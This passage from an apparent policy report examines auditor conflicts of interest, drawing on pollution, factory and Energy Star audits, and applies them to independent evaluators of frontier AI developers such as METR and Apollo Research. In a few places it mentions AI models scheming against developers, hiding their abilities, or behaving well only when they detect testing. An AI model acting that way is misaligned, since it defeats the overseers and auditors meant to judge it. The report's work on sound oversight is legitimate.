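Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income throughout, yet they reported differently under each. Better pay combined with the re-checks may have helped, because auditors had more to lose if caught.

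In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. India has since adopted one of their measures nationally, at least on paper. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, rules the environment ministry issued in August 2025 assign projects to registered auditors at random. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* adds that auditors may not take on a project if they or their firm have personal, financial or professional links to it. The auditors' work may include checks for Ecomark, India's environmental label, so the scheme could eventually provide evidence much closer to ecolabelling.

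It had barely started by the middle of 2026. In March 2026, the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to register and monitor the auditors. In a notice in late May, the council still described the application forms as available "soon".

### Who pays for factory audits, and who carries them out

Many international brands set a code of conduct for their suppliers and use outside auditors to check that the suppliers follow it. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that prohibits such hazards.

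Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations in each report, such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results.

Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, they reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2.

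Training had a clearer effect than academic education. Each extra course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Teams that included a member with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations than teams without one. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each additional year added less. All-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female teams.

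The difference linked to who paid was small compared with the change in Gujarat, although the studies measured different things and their percentages aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that received the bill probably had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. If so, the power to choose the auditor may matter more than the source of the money, and a central fund would achieve little if developers could still pick from a list of certifiers.

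These are correlations, and no second team checked for violations that the first had missed. A returning auditor might report fewer violations because the factory had fixed the ones on the last list. Short and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for the number of earlier audits. The auditing company also assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient auditors were deliberately sent to particular factories.

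Rotation may make auditors more thorough, but managers at auditing firms said that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and cheaper. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors in place for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. An auditor of a frontier AI developer would probably need time to learn its systems too.

Finding more violations doesn't necessarily improve a factory. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) treats it as uncertain whether codes of conduct and monitoring raise labour standards at all, and identifies conditions under which improvement is more likely. The Gujarat experiment is unusually informative because it measured pollution as well as how honestly auditors reported.

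### Twenty fake products and the Energy Star label

The US government's Energy Star label shows what can happen with almost no independent checking. Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

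The application form for one approved product described an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. Another approved product was an air cleaner, pictured on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They did question the figures for a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any similar product on their list, but approved it after the investigators confirmed the figures by email.

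The programme required independent verification for only four of the products:

- Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the Home Ventilating Institute, which was supposed to have tested it and had not.
- They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory.
- They approved the air cleaner even though the investigators had left out the file number of its safety certificate. An email saying that it met the standard was enough.
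- They made no decision on a string of decorative lights, for which the investigators had invented both the test results and the laboratory.

Four products are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the air cleaner shows that a third-party requirement is of little use unless someone contacts the third party.

Energy Star was not an ISO 14024 label, and at the time it relied mostly on manufacturers to certify their own products. GAO's test therefore supports having an independent check but cannot show whether conflict-of-interest rules improve one, because most of the fake products never went to an independent certifier. GAO also did not test what happened after a product went on sale, when competitors and some official spot checks could catch false claims. Those controls sometimes worked. For example, the Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the label from some of its refrigerators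 by 20 January 2010, after complaints from competitors led to a dispute over how to test them.

In December 2009, while the investigation was still under way, the Environmental Protection Agency published a plan to move the programme towards third-party certification, with approved laboratories and trade organisations testing products in most categories before they were certified. After the report, Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, described a programme that was revising its standards and certification processes after an embarrassment. Independent testing would probably have prevented the petrol-powered clock from being certified. But if manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, they can shop around, as the plants in Gujarat could.

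### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

Some people would reply that certifiers don't need such elaborate rules. A certificate is valuable only if people trust it, so a certifier that approves bad products damages its own business. On this view, honest certifiers should do well in the market and the rest should go out of business.

Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditors in Gujarat who worked for plants under the ordinary system. Fifteen understated pollution on average. The worst understated it by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were close to accurate. It is surprising that the accurate ones stayed in business, since plants chose their own auditors.

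More accurate auditors seem to have earned slightly more. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could easily be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired reputable auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply, while dirtier plants chose lenient ones.

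If this is right, reputation can keep a few honest auditors in business without making honest auditing the norm. The head of the Pollution Control Board said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad, yet misreporting remained common. A certifier can also have a reputation for accuracy among regulators and for leniency among the companies that might hire it. Whether honesty is profitable depends on which group brings in more work.

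In the Gujarat data, the more accurate auditors also appeared to earn more as consultants, so separating certification from consultancy, as ISO/IEC 17065 requires, might remove part of the reward for a good reputation. The estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence against the requirement.

Reputation might work better among a few large, well-known certifiers, which is probably what AI developers would have to choose from. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but they say recent US history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They cite a study of a credit rating agency before the financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency still issued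 the less accurate ratings, even though it had the expertise to do better and a reputation to protect.

### How strong is the evidence for each measure?

None of these studies examined a programme run under ISO 14024. They cover compulsory pollution audits, factory audits for brands and a label that mostly relied on self-certification, so applying their results to an ISO 14024 programme involves some guesswork. An ecolabel programme that publishes one fee for all applicants already removes some of the haggling that took place in Gujarat. But the Global Ecolabelling Network's audits do not retest products, so they lack the re-checks that were part of the successful reform.

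The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence:

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, payment from a central pool and random re-checks, used together | Experiment | The separate effects are unknown, and the 80% fall in false reports also reflects the bonuses |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Correlation within the experiment | The bonuses began for all auditors in the reformed group at once |
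| Payment by someone other than the audited company | Correlation | The difference was small, and the true number of violations is unknown |
| Better training and rotation of individual auditors | Correlation | Nobody independently checked the auditors' reports |
| A ban on selling other services | Correlation | Research that Short and colleagues cite links such sales to leniency, but does not test a ban |
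| Reputation alone | Weak correlation | The study measured only 17 auditors, and most of them understated pollution |
| Declarations of interest, impartiality committees and a separate decision-maker | Neither | None of these studies measured their effect |

The measures in the last row are also among the easiest to adopt, because the client still chooses and pays its certifier.

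## Who could audit AI developers without a conflict of interest?

By late 2026, the leading AI developers had begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised these evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) says that developers still largely control what gets tested, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees.

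Non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes test AI models and review safety reports, but they don't award anything like an ecolabel. If someone set up a certificate for safety claims, its certifiers and laboratories would probably come from these groups.

### METR, which takes no money from developers

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from the employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

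AI developers control METR's access to their models and private information. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies decided which private details could be made public, but they could not veto the public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

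METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the compromises METR made in working with four companies. Any company could drop out silently before approving its disclosures, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. It took no fee from any of the companies, so a rule about fees would not have prevented these compromises.

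METR's dependence on access doesn't always stop it from criticising developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This is encouraging, but a harsh review of one section is a mild test, since a finding that delayed a major release would cost Anthropic far more.

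### Apollo Research and the commercial firms

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, that is, whether they secretly work against their developers to pursue goals nobody intended. It used to operate under a non-profit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). One of its three board seats is for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first mission director.

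Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its conflict rules. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome and turns down separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

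Two of Apollo's other activities could create conflicts of interest despite those rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million. Apollo's grant was for building tools that detect scheming. The forum is the developers' own industry body, and it isn't clear whether Apollo's ban on grants from companies it evaluates covers money given through such a fund. Apollo also sells software for monitoring AI agents and prioritizes customers at the frontier of building or using them. If a developer bought the software, Apollo might later have to judge safeguards that included its own product. Having a separate product team reduces this conflict, but the product and evaluation teams belong to the same company.

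Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI as part of a pilot. OpenAI controls their access, and the two organisations have agreed limits on what the staff can see. Apollo will publish reports and has the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

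Large commercial firms have many more clients, so losing one developer's audit fee would hardly hurt them. But they are also more likely to do other business with developers. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. The data company Scale AI agreed to test models for the US government's AI institute. Scale AI said when it announced the agreement that developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, which would let them withhold a bad result. In June 2025 Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale AI.

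### Government institutes and AVERI

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need fees from developers. Brundage and colleagues put its annual public funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The institute argues that evaluations by governments and other third parties are often legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. It also describes evaluators as constructive partners who help developers improve their systems. This help is useful, but a certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 could not help fix a safeguard and then certify it. The institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do, but it still publishes only part of them.

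The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also funded by taxpayers but has far fewer resources than the British institute. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in discussions with its foreign counterparts. That is a normal job for a government agency, but it is hard to reconcile with certifying American companies that compete with foreign ones. A public auditor might be lenient with national champions even if it receives no money from them.

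AVERI, by contrast, mainly promotes auditing. Miles Brundage of AVERI, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is the corresponding author of the January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing. Other contributors include people from METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, which could all gain work if auditing spread. Not all contributors endorsed every claim. The paper still deserves consideration, since standards bodies also rely on practitioners with a stake in the outcome, but people outside the auditing business should have a say in the final rules. AVERI might be better suited to overseeing auditors than to auditing developers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whoever decides which evaluators qualify should not also carry out evaluations.

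### The independence rules that already exist

The most specific rules for frontier evaluators are in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR, AVERI, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and three other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, list the conditions that AEF-1 sets for a credible evaluation:

- enough access to the model, which means at least the freedom to send it open-ended queries and ideally a view of its internal workings;
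- enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results;
- enough time to do the job thoroughly;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings.

AEF-1 also prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. Anyone who holds direct equity in the developer, or whose immediate family does, may not take part in its evaluation.

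An evaluator can say that it follows AEF-1, but no accreditation body confirms this. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. The EU had not settled the matter either by June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be.

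Accreditation bodies can already check certifiers of AI management systems against a standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025. It applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. Under the general standard, payment by the client is a potential threat to impartiality but is permitted. The standard bans certifiers from selling management-system consultancy, and it sets two years as the usual minimum before someone who advised a company can help audit it. These rules would suit an audit of a developer's safety procedures, but they were written for audits of management systems and don't deal with an auditor's need for access to secret models.

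Brundage and colleagues go further. They want public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. They also say an audit firm should avoid "material revenue dependence" on any one client. Under their proposal, lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. The paper leaves open what to do about indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a developer's shares.

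### How much would it cost to lose one client?

An ecolabel programme with 1,000 licence holders paying equal fees gets 0.1% of its income from each, so it loses too little to matter if it withdraws a licence. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees gets 20% of its income from each. If it angers one of them, it could lose that income and might have to dismiss staff.

| Number of equal clients | Share of income from each |
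|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 7 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |

Financial auditors have a benchmark for how much a firm can depend on one client's fees. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm has extra duties when one public-interest client, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15% of its total fees for two years in a row. The firm must disclose this to the client's board or audit committee and consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. If the fees stay above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to resign. All fees from the client count, including those for consulting.

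If our AI auditor followed this rule strictly, it would need to consider outside reviews in the second year and resign from all five clients after the fifth year. With seven equal clients, each client's share would be just under the limit, but there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the auditor. It could also reduce each client's share by taking on other work. If its five clients pay $2 million each, it needs another $3.3 million to bring each share down to 15%, or another $10 million to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could earn this from AI companies outside the frontier. They also think the limit for AI auditors might have to be higher than 10% or 15% because the frontier industry is so small.

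Adding auditors can make each one more dependent on its clients. Suppose five developers hire one auditor each from a pool of three firms, so that two firms have two clients and the third has one. If the firms do no other work, each gets at least half its income from a single client. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors and low dependence on individual clients. With so few developers, these aims conflict unless each developer hires several auditors or the auditors find other income.

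A 15% limit would still be useful as a warning. If a client provides more than 15% of an auditor's income, the auditor could publish that share and have an outside reviewer check its conclusions before it reports. The reviewer should come from an organization that doesn't want the same client's business.

### Ties that a fee limit would miss

METR gets none of its income from developers, so it would pass any test based on fees. But only four companies took part in its pilot, and if one had left, METR would have lost a quarter of its report's subjects. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. An evaluator can't buy an unreleased AI model the way a paint certifier can buy a tin of paint in a shop if the manufacturer stops cooperating.

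Free use of models creates a similar dependence. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and METR says it receives "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues consider donated money to be under an evaluator's control for the funded period, but free credits only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes that they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definitions, which treat not needing a provider's approval as part of independence.

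Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission to see a model and uses free tokens from Anthropic to do the work would depend on the company operationally.

Some of these conflicts are easy to fix. An auditor could pay the ordinary price for any model it uses as a tool, and a funder could cover the cost. It's harder to decide what the auditor should do about using the audited company's models in its own work. If engineers at an audit firm use a developer's model all day to write code, they may be reluctant to lose it, and the developer might be able to see what they are working on. The firm could use a competitor's model during that audit. It should not rely on the audited model to summarise or grade evidence about that model unless a person or a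 different model checks the result. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent.

Career ties may be a bigger source of conflicts of interest than tokens. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with developers' staff, share friends with them, and have similar ideas about which risks are serious. An evaluator who isn't hoping for a job at a company may still share its blind spots. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, which should help it keep staff but doesn't address shared assumptions.

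Past advice can also compromise an auditor. METR developed an early version of the approach behind many developers' safety frameworks. If a certifier asked METR whether such frameworks work, METR would partly be judging its own work. A funding rule would not prevent this conflict, and a two-year cooling-off period might be too short, since people can stay attached to an idea for much longer.

### Who is left if the rules are strict?

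In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Both may have grown since, but audits could quickly require more people than are available. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI needs six people for four months. Running it at five developers at once would take 30 people, well above the January estimate of Apollo's entire staff, and would cover only the risk of scheming.

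The argument against strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they could exclude too many experts. Many of the people who know how frontier models are trained learned it by working for a developer, and many experts still own shares. Several leading developers have been private companies, so former employees could not easily sell. If a certifier rejected everyone with equity, a recent job at a developer or close friends on its staff, it might be left with auditors who didn't know where to look for problems. Those auditors could be honest and still miss a model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, and the resulting false certificate would be no better than one from a biased auditor. Anthropic lists this kind of expertise among its requirements for evaluators.

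This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but a weaker one against rules tied to a particular company or role. Someone with OpenAI shares can't be neutral about OpenAI, and may also want its competitors to do badly, but could still help design tests that other people run. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task under an independent lead auditor. They admit that the subcontractor could end up doing all the work, leaving the auditor as lead in name only, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

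The shortage is probably worse for some tasks than for others. Checking who approved a release, or whether a company deleted an unfavourable test result, requires full access to the records and an experienced auditor. Accounting and security firms employ many experienced auditors. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities takes much rarer knowledge. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers as auditors, since many have the technical skills and could do the work part-time. Strict rules would therefore be practical for some parts of an audit long before they were practical for all of it.

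### Four remedies and the experts they would need

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled levy, in which developers pay into a fund that a separate administrator manages. The administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither the developers nor the evaluators would help govern it. Under similar compulsory schemes, American listed companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their products. A levy would largely solve the 20% problem because a developer couldn't punish an auditor by withholding its fee. It would require no more experts than the present system and could pay to train some.

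A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum start an AI Assessment Fund with its founding members' money. That might get a fund running sooner, but it would give the developers' own forum a leading role in paying for their assessments. Even an irrevocable trust can leave an oversight body dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put $130 million into such a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

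Randomly assigning auditors was part of the reform that cut false reports in Gujarat, where many auditors could carry out the same standard measurements. For scheming tests, there might be three qualified organisations. If one has a conflict with the developer and another is fully booked, the third gets the job and the assignment isn't random. Until there are more auditors, an administrator could choose among the available teams and publish its reasons. This would at least stop the developer from picking the most agreeable one.

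Government institutes can audit developers without charging them, and the British institute had a larger technical staff in January 2026 than METR and Apollo combined. But governments hire from the same small pool of specialists as other auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues warn of political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on pay. If the state took over all the audits, it might draw away most of the staff of the non-profits that could have challenged its conclusions. It would still need the developers' permission to test unreleased models unless the law gave it a right of access. A public institute might do more good by repeating a sample of other auditors' tests, which would take fewer people.

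Disclosing conflicts of interest excludes no one from auditing, so the shortage of experts is no reason to delay it. METR's admissions about its pilot are a good example, because they let readers take its relationships with the companies into account. But evaluators can't make everything public. METR's policy has six levels of confidentiality, from public to most tightly restricted, and applies them to some information about its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to trade secrets (METR, 2026). An oversight body would need to check the restricted material for important undisclosed conflicts.

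Even with full disclosure, readers have to guess how much a tie changed the result. A buyer who learns that an auditor got 20% of its income from the developer can't tell whether the report would have been harsher without the money. That is a good reason to treat disclosure as a first step while building the levy, and to reserve the strictest conflict-of-interest rules for the person who decides on the certificate. That person needs to understand the evidence well enough to question it, but doesn't have to be one of the few hundred people who can produce it.

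## Can AI safety criteria be set by open consultation?

Under ISO 14024, the programme operator writes the certification criteria and must consult interested parties and respond to their comments. Some ecolabel programmes publish detailed records of these consultations, which show who takes part and how much their comments change the criteria. Judging by those records, open consultation could settle which risks an AI certificate covers and which procedures a developer must follow. It would work less well for setting the tests, because some of their contents are dangerous to publish and they go out of date quickly.

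### A small revision: cleaning agents for the food industry

In 2025, Nordic Ecolabelling, which runs the Nordic Swan, revised its criteria for cleaning agents used in the food industry. Its *Consultation response for Cleaning agents for use in the food industry* (2025) sets out the comments it received and its replies. The consultation ran from 10 April to 11 June and drew nine responses. Seven came from companies and an industry group, and the other two from Denmark's environmental protection agency and the Swedish standards institute. No consumer or environmental group responded.

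| Proposal | Comment | Final criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit on toxicity to water life from 30,000 to 20,000 | Iduna, a manufacturer, suggested 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Limit formaldehyde impurities to 25 parts per million | The chemical company BASF called this disproportionate | 50 parts per million |
| Tighten the limits on ingredients that don't biodegrade | KiiltoClean, a manufacturer, wanted the old limits | Old limits kept |
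| Exempt the solvent MEK from a ban on suspected hormone disruptors | The Danish agency favoured alternatives if enough were available | Exemption removed |
| Ban a group of chemicals called aminopolyphosphonates | KiiltoClean and the industry group objected | Ban kept |

Industry got some of what it asked for, but the final toxicity limit was still stricter than the old one. Ready-to-use products previously had their own limit of 300,000, and the final limit was 12 times stricter. KiiltoClean complained that the changes would force it to reformulate almost all its products for the food industry. Nordic Ecolabelling replied that it would be failing in its role if companies could meet the criteria without improving anything.

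During the consultation, BASF asked why a limit on impurities in raw materials had become ten times stricter, and Nordic Ecolabelling found that it had changed the figure by accident. The Danish agency persuaded it to accept another test for whether chemicals build up in living things, one that doesn't use fish.

The industry group represents makers of phosphonates, which bind metals in water. It asked for a stricter rule on an impurity found in two other metal-binding ingredients, and Nordic Ecolabelling declined to make the change in this revision. The request may have been sound, but it would also have disadvantaged competing products. AI developers might similarly argue for strict criteria that they already meet and their rivals don't.

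### A large revision: detergents

Revising the EU Ecolabel's criteria for six detergent product groups has been much slower. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, started the work in 2023 and held the first stakeholder meeting in March 2024. The minutes, *1st Ad-Hoc Working Group (AHWG) meeting* (Donatello, Anthonisen and colleagues, 2024), list nearly 70 participants. Most were companies and trade associations, such as Unilever and the International Fragrance Association, alongside national ecolabel bodies and government agencies. Only a few were consumer or environmental groups, and two of the largest, the European Environmental Bureau and BEUC, shared one entry.

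One proposal was to require laundry detergents to work at 20°C instead of 30°C, which would save energy. An industry representative said the performance test would need a redesign. A campaign group worried that manufacturers would add more chemicals to compensate, which could cancel the benefit. Two national representatives said that some products dissolve or bleach poorly in cold water. A year later, *Revision of the EU Ecolabel criteria for Detergent and Cleaning Products* (Lag-Brotons, La Placa and Perez Lopez, 2025) went back to 30°C, explaining that cleaning would probably suffer at 20°C and that most ecolabelled products had not been tested at that temperature.

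Participants could also send written comments until 19 April 2024. The Joint Research Centre's *Table of Comments (ToC) received after the 1st AHWG meeting* (2025), published in February 2025, ten months after that deadline, contains more than 700 comments with responses. In the meantime, three smaller groups met twice each to work on packaging, cleaning performance and products containing microbes. The Joint Research Centre held a second full meeting in March 2025, planned a third draft for that October, and expected to finish in the second quarter of 2026. *Revision of EU Ecolabel criteria for detergent products* (Lag-Brotons, La Placa and colleagues, 2025) dates the criteria under revision to June 2017.

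This consultation was roughly what ISO 14024 requires, and it seems to have stopped at least one bad idea. But it took more than two years, even though the product's chemistry changes slowly.

### How open are standard-setters in practice?

In 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a pilot to help federal buyers decide which environmental standards and ecolabels to trust. Volunteers submitted standards for furniture, flooring and paint, and a consultancy checked them against the agency's draft guidelines. Industrial Economics' *EPA Guidelines Pilot for Assessing Standards and Ecolabels for Federal Government Procurement* (2016) presents the draft results.

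The consultants checked how 36 of the standards had been written, using 14 basic criteria. Only two standards met all 14. Some of the criteria concerned openness and balance:

| Requirement | Standards that failed | Standards with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seek participation from affected groups | 9 | 3 |
| Prevent one interest from dominating | 7 | 12 |
| Have a policy on conflicts of interest | 6 | 11 |
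| Have a process for objections | 13 | 12 |
| Have a way to appeal | 7 | 9 |

The results probably make the standard-setters look worse than they were. The consultants counted missing evidence as a failure, had not yet taken account of the applicants' feedback, and admitted that 14 criteria were a lot for one topic. Still, these organisations had volunteered for the test and knew what it covered, so any that had balanced committees and conflict policies should have been able to produce the documents. The failures on conflicts of interest were also clear-cut, because all six standards that failed lacked a rule requiring disclosure of significant funding.

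Industrial Economics recommended making the rule against dominance optional but keeping the conflict-of-interest rule unchanged. It also suggested letting applicants vouch for more of their own procedures, subject to spot audits. For an AI certificate, it would be safer to require the records from the start, since the operator of a new programme can keep them as it goes along.

### Can industry take over an open process?

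An open invitation favours people who are paid to attend. A detergent manufacturer can send a chemist to every meeting, while a consumer group may have one person covering dozens of products. The attendance lists above fit this pattern, although attendance is a poor measure of influence. Companies also bring knowledge that the operator needs, as BASF did when it noticed that the limit was wrong.

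The best defence is to give the people consulted no vote on the decision. Nordic Ecolabelling could ban aminopolyphosphonates over industry's objections because it did not need industry's consent. An operator can also recruit missing groups, pay their expenses, and publish who funds each participant. The EPA's criteria covered outreach and funding disclosure but not expenses.

Seeking consensus may also weaken the criteria, because any group that holds out can bargain for a concession. ISO 14024 limits this danger by requiring only reasonable efforts to reach consensus. Industrial Economics likewise advised the EPA to put less emphasis on consensus as an outcome and treated stakeholder involvement, conflict policies and a process for objections as fundamental. But an operator that doesn't need agreement can also ignore good objections, so it should have to explain its decisions in writing.

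Companies that dislike a strict label can also set up an easier one. Forest certification is the best-known example. Environmental groups helped found the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and it now splits its members' votes equally among environmental, social and economic interests. The American paper industry's trade association soon launched its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and European forest owners founded another, now called PEFC, in 1999. Critics said the newer programmes let companies use a green label under weaker rules. Supporters replied that these programmes suited small landowners better and brought many more forests into certification. The programmes have also tightened their rules over time, so competition does not always lower standards.

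In the EPA's pilot, only one of six forestry standards passed the basic environmental test. Most covered endangered species adequately, but only one did enough on habitat damage and biodiversity. The consultants thought the test might be too rigid and suggested relaxing it. Buyers have difficulty choosing among such marks because a leaf on a pack of paper doesn't show which of these topics the standard covers. A developer that objected to a strict AI certificate could likewise back an easier one, and few customers would know the difference.

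### Companies and official bodies that write AI safety criteria

Most of the criteria that frontier developers use today come from their own safety frameworks. The company decides whom to consult, publishes the result, and can change it whenever it likes. For example, OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously, but OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders had no right to see the evidence beforehand or to receive a reply to their objections.

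The US standards agency NIST is more open, since it usually publishes drafts and lets anyone comment. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and mostly describes good practice. An executive order that year also directed NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) described this task as an unfunded mandate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though NIST still works on AI testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

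ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee. Experts normally join through their national standards bodies, and readers usually have to buy the finished standards. The committee's standards on AI management, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, set no limits on a model's capabilities.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The nearest thing to an open consultation on frontier safety criteria was the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office kept registration open for less than four weeks during the summer holidays, from 30 July to 25 August 2024. The Commission reported that nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September.

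Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Participants could answer polls, submit questions and fill in questionnaires about each draft. They could also ask to speak, but only ten people, chosen beforehand, could speak at each meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The Code came out in July 2025. In a closing message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to three drafts.

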